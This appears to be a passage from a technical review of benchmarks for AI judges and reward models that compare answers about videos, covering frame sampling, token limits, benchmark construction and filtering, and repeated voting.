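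However, either the mix of questions or the old models in the image pool could account for most of the open judges' drop from image to video. GPT-5's drop ranges from 2 to 37 points depending on which benchmarks are compared, which would be strange if the medium were the main cause. Its best-of-4 image score of 87.1% is also unusually high. By Luce's rule, that score corresponds to getting about 95% of pairs right, far above the 65% to 75% GPT-5 gets on the three pairwise image benchmarks. Video is probably harder to judge, but most of GPT-5's 37-point drop more likely comes from an image test that suited it unusually well.

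### A comparison that would isolate video

A fair comparison of image and video scores would change only the medium. This is possible for questions that can be answered from a single frame, such as "What does the man put in the cup?" Researchers could show a judge either the relevant frame or the whole clip, with the same four answers and the same human ranking. Any drop in accuracy with the clip would come from having to find the evidence in the video.

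Questions about order or motion have no single-frame version, so researchers would have to pair them with separate image questions of the same type. The quality gaps between answers would also need to match, so if 70% of people preferred the best answer to the runner-up on a video question, the same share should do so on the matching image question. Using the same systems to answer both sets would not guarantee matching gaps, because a system may be much better at images than at video. Judges also should not score answers from their own model family.

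Both sets would also need the same number of votes per pair. With nine votes per pair, the majority would choose the better answer 98% of the time if 80% of people prefer it, and 73% of the time if 60% do. Four answers form six pairs, so each question would need 54 votes. A test with 500 image questions and 500 video questions would need 54,000 votes, fewer than the roughly 94,000 used for MR²Bench-Video.

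A new group of people would then choose the best of the four answers on every question, which would give a human score to compare with the judges'. Suppose a judge scored 80% on images and 50% on video. If people scored 85% on both, the judge would have a weakness specific to video. If people also fell to about 50% on video, the judge's low video score would more likely be due to answers that are hard for anyone to rank.

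Researchers could run a partial test without collecting new votes. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are in both candidate pools, so the test could measure how often a judge picks the best of their three answers on each benchmark. Researchers could use InternVL3-78B as the judge to avoid self-preference, and limit the image set to visual question answering. This would remove the old models and the safety questions from the comparison, but the quality gaps and the reliability of the labels could still differ.

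## Judging answers about order, motion and brief events

A judge usually receives a video as a limited number of still frames, so the moment needed to answer a question may be missing from its input. Even if the moment is included, the judge may misread it or choose the wrong answer. More frames could fix the first problem but not necessarily the second, and an accuracy score alone doesn't distinguish them.

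### What the judge has to check

Answers about a video can disagree in several ways that answers about an image cannot. The table gives examples from the tea video.

| Point of disagreement | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an event happened | Does a spoon fall? | A frame from the half second of the fall |
| Order | Does the water or the milk go in first? | A frame of each, with their order |
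| Direction | Is the spoon falling or rising? | Two frames during the movement |
| Duration | How long does he pour the water? | Frames near the start and end of the pour |
| Count | How many times does he pour something? | A frame from each pour and one in between |
| Cause | Why does the spoon fall? | Frames of his elbow just before and during the fall |

One well-chosen frame can be enough to answer some questions about a video, as with an image. For "What does the man put in the cup at the start?", a frame at 5 seconds shows the tea bag. Judging the order of the water and the milk normally requires two frames. A frame at 25 seconds shows the water and one at 34 seconds shows the milk, and the judge needs both, in order, to prefer answer A to answer C, which reverses them.

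A single frame can reveal the order of events if an earlier event left a visible trace. If the frame at 34 seconds shows milk going into a cup of dark tea, the judge can reject answer C from that frame alone. A correct verdict about order therefore doesn't prove that a judge can follow a sequence. The spoon's disappearance from the counter between two frames is more ambiguous, because the man could have put it in a drawer.

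### How often sampled frames catch a brief event

Suppose a program takes $n$ evenly spaced frames from a video lasting $T$ seconds. The frames are $T/n$ seconds apart. If an event lasts $d$ seconds and starts at a random time, the chance that at least one frame catches it is

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{dn}{T}\right)$$

The table applies this to two-second events in a ten-minute video. The last column treats the timing of the two events as independent.

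| Frames | Gap between frames | Event appears in at least one frame | Event appears in two or more | Two separate events both appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 37.5 s | 5% | 0% | 0.3% |
| 64 | 9.4 s | 21% | 0% | 5% |
| 128 | 4.7 s | 43% | 0% | 18% |
| 180 | 3.3 s | 60% | 0% | 36% |
| 600 | 1.0 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These frame counts are realistic. Wei and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 at most 16 frames per video when they tested it on VURB, and they trained their own reward models with up to 180. Even with 180 frames, a two-second event would appear in only one, and a single frame of a spoon in mid-air doesn't show which way the spoon is moving.

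The fall in the tea video lasts half a second. Sixteen frames from that 40-second clip are 2.5 seconds apart, so there is a 20% chance that one of them shows the fall. At one frame per second, the chance would be 50%.

Sampled frames can misrepresent a repeated movement even when every frame shows it. If the man stirred his tea once per second and the frames were one second apart, the spoon would be in the same place in each frame and seem still. Counting the turns reliably takes more than two frames per turn.

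### What a judge relies on when it misses the event

A judge that has to choose will pick an answer even if it never received the evidence. It can still compare how fluent, detailed or plausible the answers are. Without a frame of the fall, it might assume the spoon in answer B was made up and wrongly choose A. It might also choose B for the extra detail, which would be correct only by luck.

Instructions can encourage this. In VideoRewardBench, Zhang and colleagues prompted general-purpose models to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, but also to ignore length.

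Wei and colleagues describe a pair of answers on which GPT-5.2 missed a "sharp point" event in the video and preferred the wrong answer, while both of their own models chose correctly. They present this as an oversight by GPT-5.2, but it was given at most 16 frames, and the event may not have appeared in any of them.

GPT-5.2's results on long videos hint more broadly that judges use cues in the text. Sixteen frames from a 30-minute video are almost two minutes apart, yet GPT-5.2 got 63.0% of VURB's long-video pairs right, compared with 62.6% of the pairs about general, shorter videos. Most of the long-video questions may concern things that stay visible for minutes, or GPT-5.2 may have drawn heavily on the long written reasoning in the answers. Testing it on the same pairs without frames would help separate these explanations.

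Both benchmarks control for answer length. In VideoRewardBench, the better answers average 102.9 words and the worse ones 104.6. For VURB, Wei and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by less than 25%. These controls don't remove differences in fluency or plausibility.

### The construction of VideoRewardBench

VideoRewardBench's 1,563 pairs cover 1,559 questions about 1,482 videos. About 60% of the videos last a minute or less, and none lasts more than ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues took the questions from ten existing benchmarks.

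| Part | Pairs | Source benchmarks | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form perception | 283 | VCGBench-Diverse | Majority vote of three annotators |
| Short-form perception | 413 | MVBench (313), VideoHallucer (100) | Known answer |
| Knowledge | 238 | MMVU (162), Video-MMMU (43), MMWorld (33) | Known answer, plus a human check of the reasoning |
| Reasoning | 278 | VSI-Bench (142), Video-MME (68), MMBench-Video (68) | Known answer, plus a human check of the reasoning |
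| Safety | 351 | Video-SafetyBench | Automatic safety score, then majority vote of three annotators |

Zhang and colleagues filtered the short-form perception, knowledge and reasoning questions twice. They first removed those that a strong model answered correctly without the video, then those that Qwen2-VL-7B, a smaller vision-language model, answered correctly with it. They didn't apply these filters to the long-form perception or safety questions, which are open-ended.

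Long-form perception covers detailed descriptions and questions about space and time. Three models, chosen at random from five, answered each question, giving three pairs of answers. Annotators picked the better answer in each pair, or declared a tie, and rated the strength of their preference. Zhang and colleagues dropped ties and pairs without a majority. If several pairs remained for a question, they discarded the one with the strongest preference and chose one of the others at random. This made the test harder by favouring closely matched answers.

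In short-form perception, each pair consists of the correct option and an incorrect one.

To build the knowledge and reasoning pairs, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question ten times. They kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Three annotators then read the reasoning behind the correct answer, and the pair was discarded if any of them found a critical flaw.

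A correct answer with weak reasoning could still pass this check. In one published example, the question is which metal is reacting with water in the video. The chosen response picks sodium, partly because sodium is common in school demonstrations, while the rejected response picks potassium because the reaction looks violent. A judge that favoured the response based more on the video could get this pair wrong.

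The safety questions look harmless as text but ask for something harmful once combined with the video. Six models answered each question, and Zhang and colleagues kept those for which more than half the answers were unsafe. They paired a safe answer with an unsafe one of similar length and kept the pair if annotators confirmed the labels.

### Scores by type of question

The table gives pairwise accuracy on each part (chance is 50%). VideoDRM's results come from Wei and colleagues and the rest from Yang and colleagues.

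| Judge | Short-form perception | Reasoning | Knowledge | Long-form perception | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.4% | 62.6% | 67.6% | 68.9% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | 61.5% | 73.1% | 73.9% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 68.0% | 72.7% | 47.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.8% | 56.8% | 61.6% | 77.7% | 72.1% |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | 56.9% | 60.4% | 66.4% | 67.8% | 80.1% |
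| Skywork-VL-Reward | 51.1% | 55.3% | 53.8% | 72.1% | 82.1% |
| VideoDRM | 56.2% | 56.8% | 54.2% | 73.9% | 80.3% |

All seven judges score below 63% on short-form perception. GPT-5 scores about seven points above chance, with a margin of error of about five points.

Short-form perception is the closest of the five parts to a test of temporal judgment, but it combines pairs from MVBench and VideoHallucer. MVBench has 20 types of task that require temporal understanding. VideoHallucer checks whether a model accepts false claims about a video, and only some of those claims concern time. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two. GPT-5 got about 237 of the 413 pairs right. Its accuracy on the MVBench pairs would be about 50% if it got 80 of the 100 VideoHallucer pairs right, or about 60% if it got 50 of them right.

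The reasoning score is even less specific to time. About half of the reasoning part comes from VSI-Bench, and the questions selected from it cover spatial matters such as room size, the distance between objects and the best route through a space.

Judging safety pairs may require little perception of the video. In the published example, a user asks how to develop a device shown in the video, and the chosen response is a one-sentence refusal. A judge that always preferred refusals would get such a pair right without seeing any frames.

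Scores on individual parts can also differ more between tests than the averages do. The two teams' averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro are nearly the same, but on long-form perception Zhang and colleagues report 70.7% and Yang and colleagues report 47.7%. Yang and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the 47.7% score is doubtful.

### How removing easy questions lowers scores

Removing questions that a model can answer from text alone makes a benchmark a better test of video, but it can push scores below chance. Suppose the more plausible answer is correct on 600 of 1,000 yes/no questions, and a judge recognizes the deciding event 20% of the time and otherwise picks the plausible answer. It gets the 600 right, plus 20% of the other 400, for a total of 68%. Removing the 600 lowers its score to 20%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

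Now suppose a filter removes the 600 questions on which the plausible answer is correct. The same judge scores 20% on the remaining 400, far worse than a coin toss, although its ability hasn't changed.

The real filters are less extreme. In a multiple-choice pair, for example, the rejected option may not be the wrong answer the filtering model chose. Even so, 23 of 28 judges scored below 50% on short-form perception in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Unreadable verdicts probably explain some of the lowest scores, and filtering is a likely reason so many others fell below chance.

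Molmo2-4B's results fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues report that it answers 75.1% of MVBench questions correctly when choosing from all the options. As a judge, before any reward training, it picks the correct answer in only 47.9% of short-form pairs, even though it chooses between only two answers and about three-quarters of the pairs come from MVBench. The VideoHallucer questions and the judging format may also have lowered its score.

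Filtering can also raise the share of questions whose marked answer is wrong. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. If the filters remove 80% of the correctly marked questions but none of those 20, that share rises from 2% to about 9%.

### Tests with missing or shuffled frames

Changing a video's frames while keeping the question and answers the same tests temporal judgment directly. For the tea video, each change would remove different evidence.

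| Frames given to the judge | What it could still learn |
|---|---|
| Original order | The events that the frames caught and their order |
| Shuffled | Which events occurred, but not their order unless they left traces |
| One frame | The setting and perhaps one event |
| None | Only what the question and answers suggest |

If shuffling a video's frames didn't change a judge's accuracy on questions about order, the judge would not be relying on the sequence of frames. The published results for VideoRewardBench and VURB don't include this test.

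Zhang and colleagues tested judges on a single frame. LLaVA-Critic-72B scored 52.0% with one frame and 63.0% with 64. Much of its accuracy above chance therefore depends on the additional frames. MM-RLHF-Reward's score changed little, which suggests the model relies mainly on the text or on what a single frame can show. Neither result isolates temporal judgment, because extra frames also help a judge find objects that don't appear in a single frame.

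Islam and Song tried to prevent judges from using text cues in PlaylistEval. They gave two models only the text and had them rank the correct answer and its four altered versions from best to worst, then rejected the set if both models recovered the exact order. But a model that swapped two neighbouring answers would still get nine of the ten pairs right, so a set could pass the check even if most of its ranking could be inferred from the text.

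Removing either the frames or the transcript lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 points. If only the frames distinguished the answers, a judge that scored 60% with both inputs should lose about 10 points and fall to chance when the frames are removed. The smaller losses suggest that some text cues may remain.

Other order-sensitive tests measure how well models answer questions, not how well they judge answers. Yang and colleagues report that Molmo2-4B scores 72.8% on one test of temporal understanding, TempCompass, and 39.9% on another, TOMATO, so the score depends heavily on the choice of test.

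*Moment-Video* (2026) focuses on brief events and uses a stricter scoring rule. Each model gets each four-option question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and earns credit only if it is right every time. Independent random guesses would earn credit about 0.4% of the time. A similar rule for judges would require a correct verdict in both orders of the two answers. Models receive at most 128 frames, or 50 for GPT-5.4, so a model could answer wrongly because the event fell between frames.

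### Failure to see and failure to compare

Suppose a judge recognizes the deciding evidence on a share $s$ of questions. Let $c$ be its accuracy on those questions and $g$ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$a = sc + (1-s)g$$

GPT-5 could score 57.4% on short-form perception with very different rates of recognizing the evidence. If it is right 95% of the time when it recognizes the evidence and 50% of the time otherwise, it recognizes the evidence on only 16% of questions. If misleading text lowers that 50% to 40%, it recognizes the evidence on 32%. It could also recognize the evidence every time but compare the answers badly.

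Islam and Song examined 100 pairs that the four strongest judges in their test got wrong, and assigned each error a cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search program didn't find the relevant part of the video | about 61% |
| It found the right part, but the sampled frames missed the moment | about 15% |
| The judge had the evidence but reasoned wrongly | about 16% |
| The judge misread a clear frame | about 6% |
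| The reference label was doubtful | about 2% |

In about three-quarters of these cases, the judge never received the evidence. The search program took two frames from each relevant 30-second stretch. If those frames were 15 seconds apart, they would capture a two-second event only 13% of the time.

The 61% reflects how hard it is to search about 100 hours of video, so it doesn't apply to a short clip that a judge receives in full. Missed moments and faulty reasoning were about equally common among the other errors.

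Islam and Song also varied how much detail and reasoning one judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, could use. More detail in each frame changed its accuracy by at most 1.3 points. Raising its reasoning from the minimal to the low setting helped it compare the answers, increasing accuracy from 51.7% to 59.2%. The high setting reached only 59.7%, since more reasoning couldn't supply missing evidence.

In *VideoJudge*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the two abilities. They gave text-only judges a detailed description of each video, written by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and gave other judges the frames. One test measured how often a judge rated a correct answer above an incorrect one on LongVideoBench, a set of questions about long videos.

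| Judge | Input | Correct answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Description | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Frames | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Frames | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames | 71% |

Using a stronger model's description of the video, the small text-only model compared the answers fairly well. It did better than the 7-billion-parameter model that received frames, although Waheed and colleagues conclude that video input is crucial. This suggests that the 7-billion-parameter judge is limited by how well it perceives the video, but the two judges also differ in their training.

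A cleaner test would give the same judge either the frames or an accurate timeline written by a person. For the tea video, the timeline would list the tea bag at 5 seconds, the falling spoon at 18, the water at 25 and the milk at 34. If the judge chose B with the timeline but A with the frames, the problem would be that it didn't perceive the events correctly in the frames. If it chose A both times, more frames alone would be unlikely to help.

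## Long videos and long answers

A vision-language model used as a judge can process only a limited number of tokens at once. Its input grows with the number of video frames, the length of each answer's reasoning and the number of candidates. But a long video doesn't always produce a long input, and judges don't always do worse on long videos.

### Token budgets

The number of tokens in a video input depends heavily on the model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, video questions were longer than image questions for Molmo2 but shorter for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL allows up to 16,384 tokens for a single image but at most 768 for a video frame, so one large image can use more tokens than 21 frames.

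At 768 tokens per frame, Qwen3-VL's average video input of 2,180 tokens would hold fewer than three frames. The model must have received very few frames or used far fewer tokens for most of them, but Yang and colleagues don't say which. Molmo2's longer inputs brought no clear advantage. After the same joint-scoring training, Molmo2-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B scored within half a point of each other on MR²Bench-Video. The two models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show how either would do with more visual tokens.

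Answers in VURB average about 1,143 words, or roughly 1,500 tokens at four tokens for every three words. The table adds four answers of that length to each average input. The average inputs already include the benchmarks' own questions and answers, which are often short, so the totals are slightly too high.

| Model and medium | Average input | With four long answers | Share taken by the long answers |
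|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2, video | 12,539 | 18,635 | 33% |
| Molmo2, images | 2,636 | 8,732 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL, video | 2,180 | 8,276 | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL, images | 4,896 | 10,992 | 55% |

Yang and colleagues trained their joint scorer on sequences of up to 24,576 tokens. An average Molmo2 video input leaves room for seven long answers, and 16 such answers would bring the total to about 36,900 tokens. VURB's longest answer is 16,086 words, which together with an average video would exceed the limit. The limit applies to training, so the model may accept longer inputs, but it wasn't trained to score them.

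Long answers also reduce the savings from joint scoring, because the video makes up less of the input. With four long answers, independent scoring would process about 3.0 times as many tokens as joint scoring for an average Molmo2 video, and only 1.8 times as many for Qwen3-VL.

### Frames, resolution and room for answers

For a judge that receives all the candidates together, the input length is

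$$L = Fv + q + Na$$

where $F$ is the number of frames, $v$ the tokens per frame, $q$ the length of the question, $N$ the number of candidates and $a$ the tokens per candidate. The tokens per frame usually grow with the frame's area, so doubling both its width and height makes $v$ about four times as large.

The next table shows how many frames fit into 24,576 tokens, assuming a 100-token question and either 100 or 400 tokens per frame.

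| Candidates | Frames at 100 tokens each | Frames at 400 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Four short answers (140 tokens each) | 239 | 59 |
| Four long answers (1,524 tokens each) | 183 | 45 |
| Eight long answers | 122 | 30 |

In a ten-minute video, 183 evenly spaced frames are 3.3 seconds apart, and 45 are 13 seconds apart. More frames improve the chance of catching a brief event, while higher resolution makes small objects and text easier to make out. The better choice depends on the question, but sampling frames at fixed intervals doesn't take the question into account.

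When Wei and colleagues tested most open models on VURB, they adjusted the frame sampling and resolution to the length of the video. Videos of up to 30 seconds got two frames per second at 512 × 512 pixels. Videos longer than four minutes got 240 frames at 448 × 448 pixels, which is 23% fewer pixels per frame. Beyond four minutes, a longer video therefore adds no tokens, and its frames are spaced further apart.

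### The construction of VURB

VURB, which Wei and colleagues published in May 2026, tests judges on answers with long written reasoning. Its 2,100 pairs come from eight existing video benchmarks.

| Group | Pairs | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| General video | 797 | Video-MME, short and medium videos (406); MVBench (256); MotionBench (135) |
| Video reasoning | 858 | Video-MMLU (303); VideoReasonBench (229); MMVU (215); VSI-Bench (111) |
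| Long video | 445 | LVBench (345); Video-MME, long videos (100) |

Five vision-language models answered the questions: three versions of Qwen3-VL, ByteDance's Seed1.6-VL-Thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A small text model, Qwen3-4B, compared each final answer with the known correct answer. Wei and colleagues dropped questions that all five models got right or all five got wrong. For the remaining questions, they paired a correct response with an incorrect one of similar length.

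Three annotators then checked whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. If any annotator objected, Wei and colleagues discarded the pair, which reduced the set from 2,450 to 2,100 pairs. In VideoRewardBench, annotators checked the reasoning only in the correct response. VURB's labels show which response is correct rather than which one people prefer.

The preferred responses average 1,143 words and the rejected ones 1,159, according to the paper's table of statistics, but its text gives the 1,143 figure in tokens. Words are more likely to be the correct unit, because the text also gives VideoRewardBench's average of 104 in tokens, although Zhang and colleagues, who built that benchmark, counted words.

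Of VURB's 440 videos, 214 last no more than a minute, 158 last between one and five minutes, and only 68 last longer than five minutes, up to an hour. The 445 long-video pairs therefore come from at most 68 videos, an average of at least 6.5 pairs per video. If a judge misreads one video, it may get several pairs wrong, so the uncertainty in a long-video score is probably larger than the ±4.5 points that 445 unrelated pairs would give.

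### Results on long videos

Judges generally did better on VURB's long-video pairs than on its general ones. The table lists the frame limits and scores of seven judges that compared each pair eight times.

| Judge | Most frames | Gap between frames in a one-hour video | General | Reasoning | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6-VL-Thinking | 240 | 15 s | 61.6% | 60.3% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 3 min 45 s | 62.6% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
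| Qwen3VL-Plus | 120 | 30 s | 56.5% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 240 | 15 s | 57.1% | 52.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 240 | 15 s | 51.3% | 51.0% | 57.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 12 | 5 min | 52.8% | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 12 | 5 min | 50.1% | 50.7% | 55.6% |

Fifteen of the 18 judges in the full results scored higher on long videos than on general ones. GPT-5.2's difference of 0.4 points is well within the usual margin of error of about 5.5 points. Seed1.6's difference of 7.4 points exceeds that margin, although reusing the same videos would widen it.

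The two groups contain different questions, so these scores don't show that longer videos are easier to judge. General questions from MotionBench and MVBench can depend on a small movement or the order of two events, while the evidence in a long video may stay visible for minutes. Scores by source benchmark would help test this explanation, but Wei and colleagues don't report them.

The filters may also have removed the hardest long-video questions. If all five models missed the moment that determined the answer, they may all have answered incorrectly, and the filters would have excluded the question. If one guessed correctly, the annotators could still have rejected its reasoning.

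The written reasoning may also help judges by describing scenes missing from the frames they see. Judges can then check whether each description is consistent and whether it fits the other answer.

The results under different frame limits give some support to explanations that don't depend on fine visual detail. The two InternVL models had at most 12 frames, yet they scored 3.9 and 5.5 points higher on long videos than on general ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with up to 240 frames, scored 5.8 points higher. If the long-video pairs often depended on brief events, the InternVL models should have done much worse on them.

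VURB's voting rule, which counts ties as wrong, probably doesn't explain the judges' advantage on long videos. If the advantage came from judges splitting their votes less often on long videos, it should shrink as more votes make ties rarer. Across the 15 judges that compare pairs, the advantage averaged 4.4 points with either two or eight votes. Wei and colleagues don't report a test of the other explanations. Giving the judges only the final answer from each response would help show how much the written reasoning matters.

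### The same questions with more video

Islam and Song tested the effect of length more directly by adding more video while keeping the questions and answers the same. Each question in PlaylistEval depends on evidence from two segments of 10 to 30 minutes each. The judge's frames came only from those two segments, about an hour of video, in the shortest version and from a collection of about 100 hours in the longest.

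Judges always received 128 frames, which a search program took from the 64 half-minute stretches that seemed most relevant to the question. They also received the audio or a transcript of those stretches. For comparison, the researchers tried frames spaced evenly across the whole collection.

| Judge | About 1 hour, with search | About 100 hours, with search | About 100 hours, evenly spaced frames |
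|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 73.6% | 67.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 63.9% | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 62.9% | 59.7% | 49.2% |

With search, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points as the video grew a hundredfold. When ranking the segments in a collection, the search program placed both of the right ones in its top ten for only 37.9% of questions.

The results with evenly spaced frames suggest that judges don't always need to see the relevant evidence. Over 100 hours, 128 evenly spaced frames are 47 minutes apart. The evidence for a question lasts at most 15 minutes in total, split between two places, so the frames have less than a 3% chance of showing both. Gemini 3.7 Flash still scored 71.0% and GPT-5.6 Terra 69.7%, compared with 75.4% and 72.5% with search.

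Most of these two judges' accuracy above the 50% chance level therefore probably comes from something other than the cited evidence. The wording of the answers may give clues, or the same people and places may appear elsewhere in the collection. The drop in accuracy from one hour to 100 hours may understate how much length hurts a judge on questions that require finding the evidence.

Dedicated video judges did poorly even with search. IXC-2.5-Reward scored 52.7%, VideoJudge-3B 48.3% and VideoJudge-7B 47.8%. Islam and Song attribute the low scores to the judges' training on short videos. But most of the small general-purpose models also scored between 44% and 57%, so the judges' small size may explain their scores just as well.

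### Training on video and image preferences

Wei and colleagues' training experiment also bears on whether skill on shorter videos transfers to longer ones. They built the discriminative VideoDRM and the generative VideoGRM from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, leaving the component that processes images and frames unchanged.

The researchers built their 35,000 video pairs from questions in two existing training sets, Video-R1 and Video-Holmes. Two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B answered each question four times. Qwen3-4B sorted the answers into correct and incorrect, and a larger Qwen model checked that the reasoning supported each answer. The researchers also added 210,000 pairs about still images from three other projects.

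VideoDRM was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss for three passes through the data. VideoGRM was trained with GRPO, using four sampled judgments per pair. Each judgment received a reward of 1 if it chose the correct answer and 0 otherwise. During training, both models received up to 180 frames per video and 32,000 tokens in total.

| Model and training data | General | Reasoning | Long | Overall |
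|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, before training | 51.3% | 51.0% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| VideoDRM, video pairs only | 67.5% | 63.4% | 51.7% | 62.5% |
| VideoDRM, video and image pairs | 65.6% | 62.8% | 62.2% | 63.8% |
| VideoGRM, video pairs only | 54.8% | 53.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| VideoGRM, video and image pairs | 54.7% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

After training on video pairs alone, VideoDRM did well on general videos but scored close to chance on long ones. Adding pairs about still images raised its long-video score by 10.5 points, or about 47 more pairs judged correctly. VideoGRM improved by 8.8 points on long videos and 8.5 on reasoning.

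Image data may help because it covers a wider range of questions and answers. All the answers in the video training data came from two closely related models, so a reward model could learn to recognize mistakes typical of those models. But the full mixture also has seven times as many examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of images from that of quantity. Adding 210,000 varied video pairs instead of the image data would be a fairer comparison.

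VideoDRM's improvement over the original model on long videos also depends on VURB's scoring rule, which penalizes guessing only in judges that compare pairs. After the usual correction for guessing, the original model scores about 33% on long videos and the fully trained VideoDRM about 24%. VideoGRM, which follows the same procedure as the original model, scores about 40%. VideoDRM may therefore be worse at judging long videos, despite its higher overall score.

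### More frames

Extra frames help some kinds of judges much more than others. Zhang and colleagues tested six judges on VideoRewardBench, giving them between 1 and 64 frames per video.

| Kind of judge | Example | Effect of more frames |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, trained to judge | LLaVA-Critic-72B | Rose from 52.0% to 63.0% |
| General vision-language model | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Smaller overall gain; 6-point loss on safety from 2 to 64 frames |
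| Discriminative | Skywork-VL-Reward | Varied widely with few frames, then settled |
| Semi-scalar | MM-RLHF-Reward | Fell slightly, then settled |

LLaVA-Critic-72B scored 63.0% with 64 frames, the same as with 32 frames in the main test. This is unsurprising because most of the benchmark's videos are short, and 32 frames from a one-minute video are already less than two seconds apart. Zhang and colleagues don't report results by video length, so it's unclear whether more frames would help on the longer videos.

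They suggest that general models gain less because they are weaker evaluators and have trouble with large visual inputs. The safety result is consistent with the second reason. A general model may do worse as more frames fill its input, even though each frame adds information.

Frame limits also affect comparisons in the main VideoRewardBench results. Zhang and colleagues usually gave open models as many frames as the context limit and GPU memory allowed. InternVL3-78B received 8 frames and scored 58.0% overall, while the smaller InternVL3-8B received 32 and scored 57.3%. The larger model may be a better judge than this small lead suggests, because it had fewer frames. Among commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received 20 frames and GPT-4o 50, while Gemini 2.5 Pro processed one frame per second, or up to 600 for a ten-minute video.

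### Repeated judgments

Another way to use more computing power is to run the judge several times on the same frames. Zhang and colleagues did this up to nine times per pair, with some randomness in the output, and reversed the order of the two answers in half the runs. For generative judges, they then took a majority vote.

| Judge | Kind | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Generative, reinforcement learning | +14.3 points with nine runs |
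| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | +10.6 points with nine runs |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | Generative, supervised training | +6.7 points with nine runs |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General model | +5.5 points with nine runs |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General model | +2.0 points with five runs, +0.9 with nine |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | Semi-scalar | +2.0 points with seven runs, adding up the scores |
| Discriminative models | Discriminative | None, because their scores don't vary |

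MM-RLHF-Reward gained nothing from a majority vote. A vote counts only which answer scored higher in each run, while adding up the scores also takes into account how much higher it scored. If the better answer scores much higher in one run and slightly lower in two others, it loses the vote but can still have the higher total.

Part of the gain from voting may only make up for randomness the experiment introduced. Even with voting over nine runs, LLaVA-Critic-72B did worse with the usual random sampling than in a single run where it always chose the most likely next token. With less randomness, nine runs beat that single run. A fair test of voting would compare repeated runs with a judge's best single-run setting.

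Voting also can't fix every error. In a separate test with up to 21 runs, R1-Reward and its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, approached a similar ceiling. Repeated runs on long inputs also take a lot of computation. Eight comparisons of two long answers about an average Molmo2 video would process about 125,000 tokens, unless the program stored and reused its work on the video.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

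A long answer can contain many correct statements and one serious mistake. A judge can check the answer against a list of separate claims instead of giving a single verdict on the whole. *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark of long-form questions about films, labels each claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted in the answer.

For the tea video, one claim might be that a spoon falls and another that the water goes in before the milk. Answer A omits the first claim and asserts the second, while Answer C asserts the first and contradicts the second. These labels show where each answer goes wrong, but choosing the better answer still requires a rule for weighing an omission against a contradiction.

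In a reliability test, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each labeled the same 27,875 claims, taken from answers to 200 questions about 55 films. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which two judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two judges agreed on 85% of claims and were expected to agree on 40% by chance, kappa would be 0.75. The measured values ranged from 0.71 to 0.78, with the highest between the two GPT-5.6 models.

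This is fairly strong agreement, but judges can agree and still be wrong, especially if they come from the same family. The method also depends on a complete and accurate list of claims. If the list for the tea video left out the spoon, answers A and B would get the same labels.

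## When the candidates are generated images or videos

Candidates from an image or video generator usually share only a written prompt, and each has its own pixels or frames. In image editing, the candidates also share a source image.

For generated videos, joint scoring barely reduces the number of tokens processed. If a request takes 100 tokens and each video takes 12,000, scoring four videos separately takes 48,400 tokens, and scoring them together takes 48,100.

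A prompt also often has no single correct answer, since many different results would satisfy "a man making tea". Some prompts include details that a program can check, such as an object's position, but programs still make mistakes. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared two ways of getting correct images on 398 such prompts. The difference between the two was larger when measured by a judge based on object detection than when people judged the images, while vision-language models detected little or no difference.

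Human preferences can be unstable when the candidates are close. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) collected three rounds of human judgments on the same 240 pairs of videos from three versions of one generator. On average, two rounds agreed on only 59.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Choices within a round were consistent, with cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) on only 2% of prompts. If every pair had a better video and each vote independently picked it with the same probability, 59.4% agreement would mean that votes were right about 72% of the time, so a perfect judge would match a single vote only about that often.

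### Separate qualities and one overall preference

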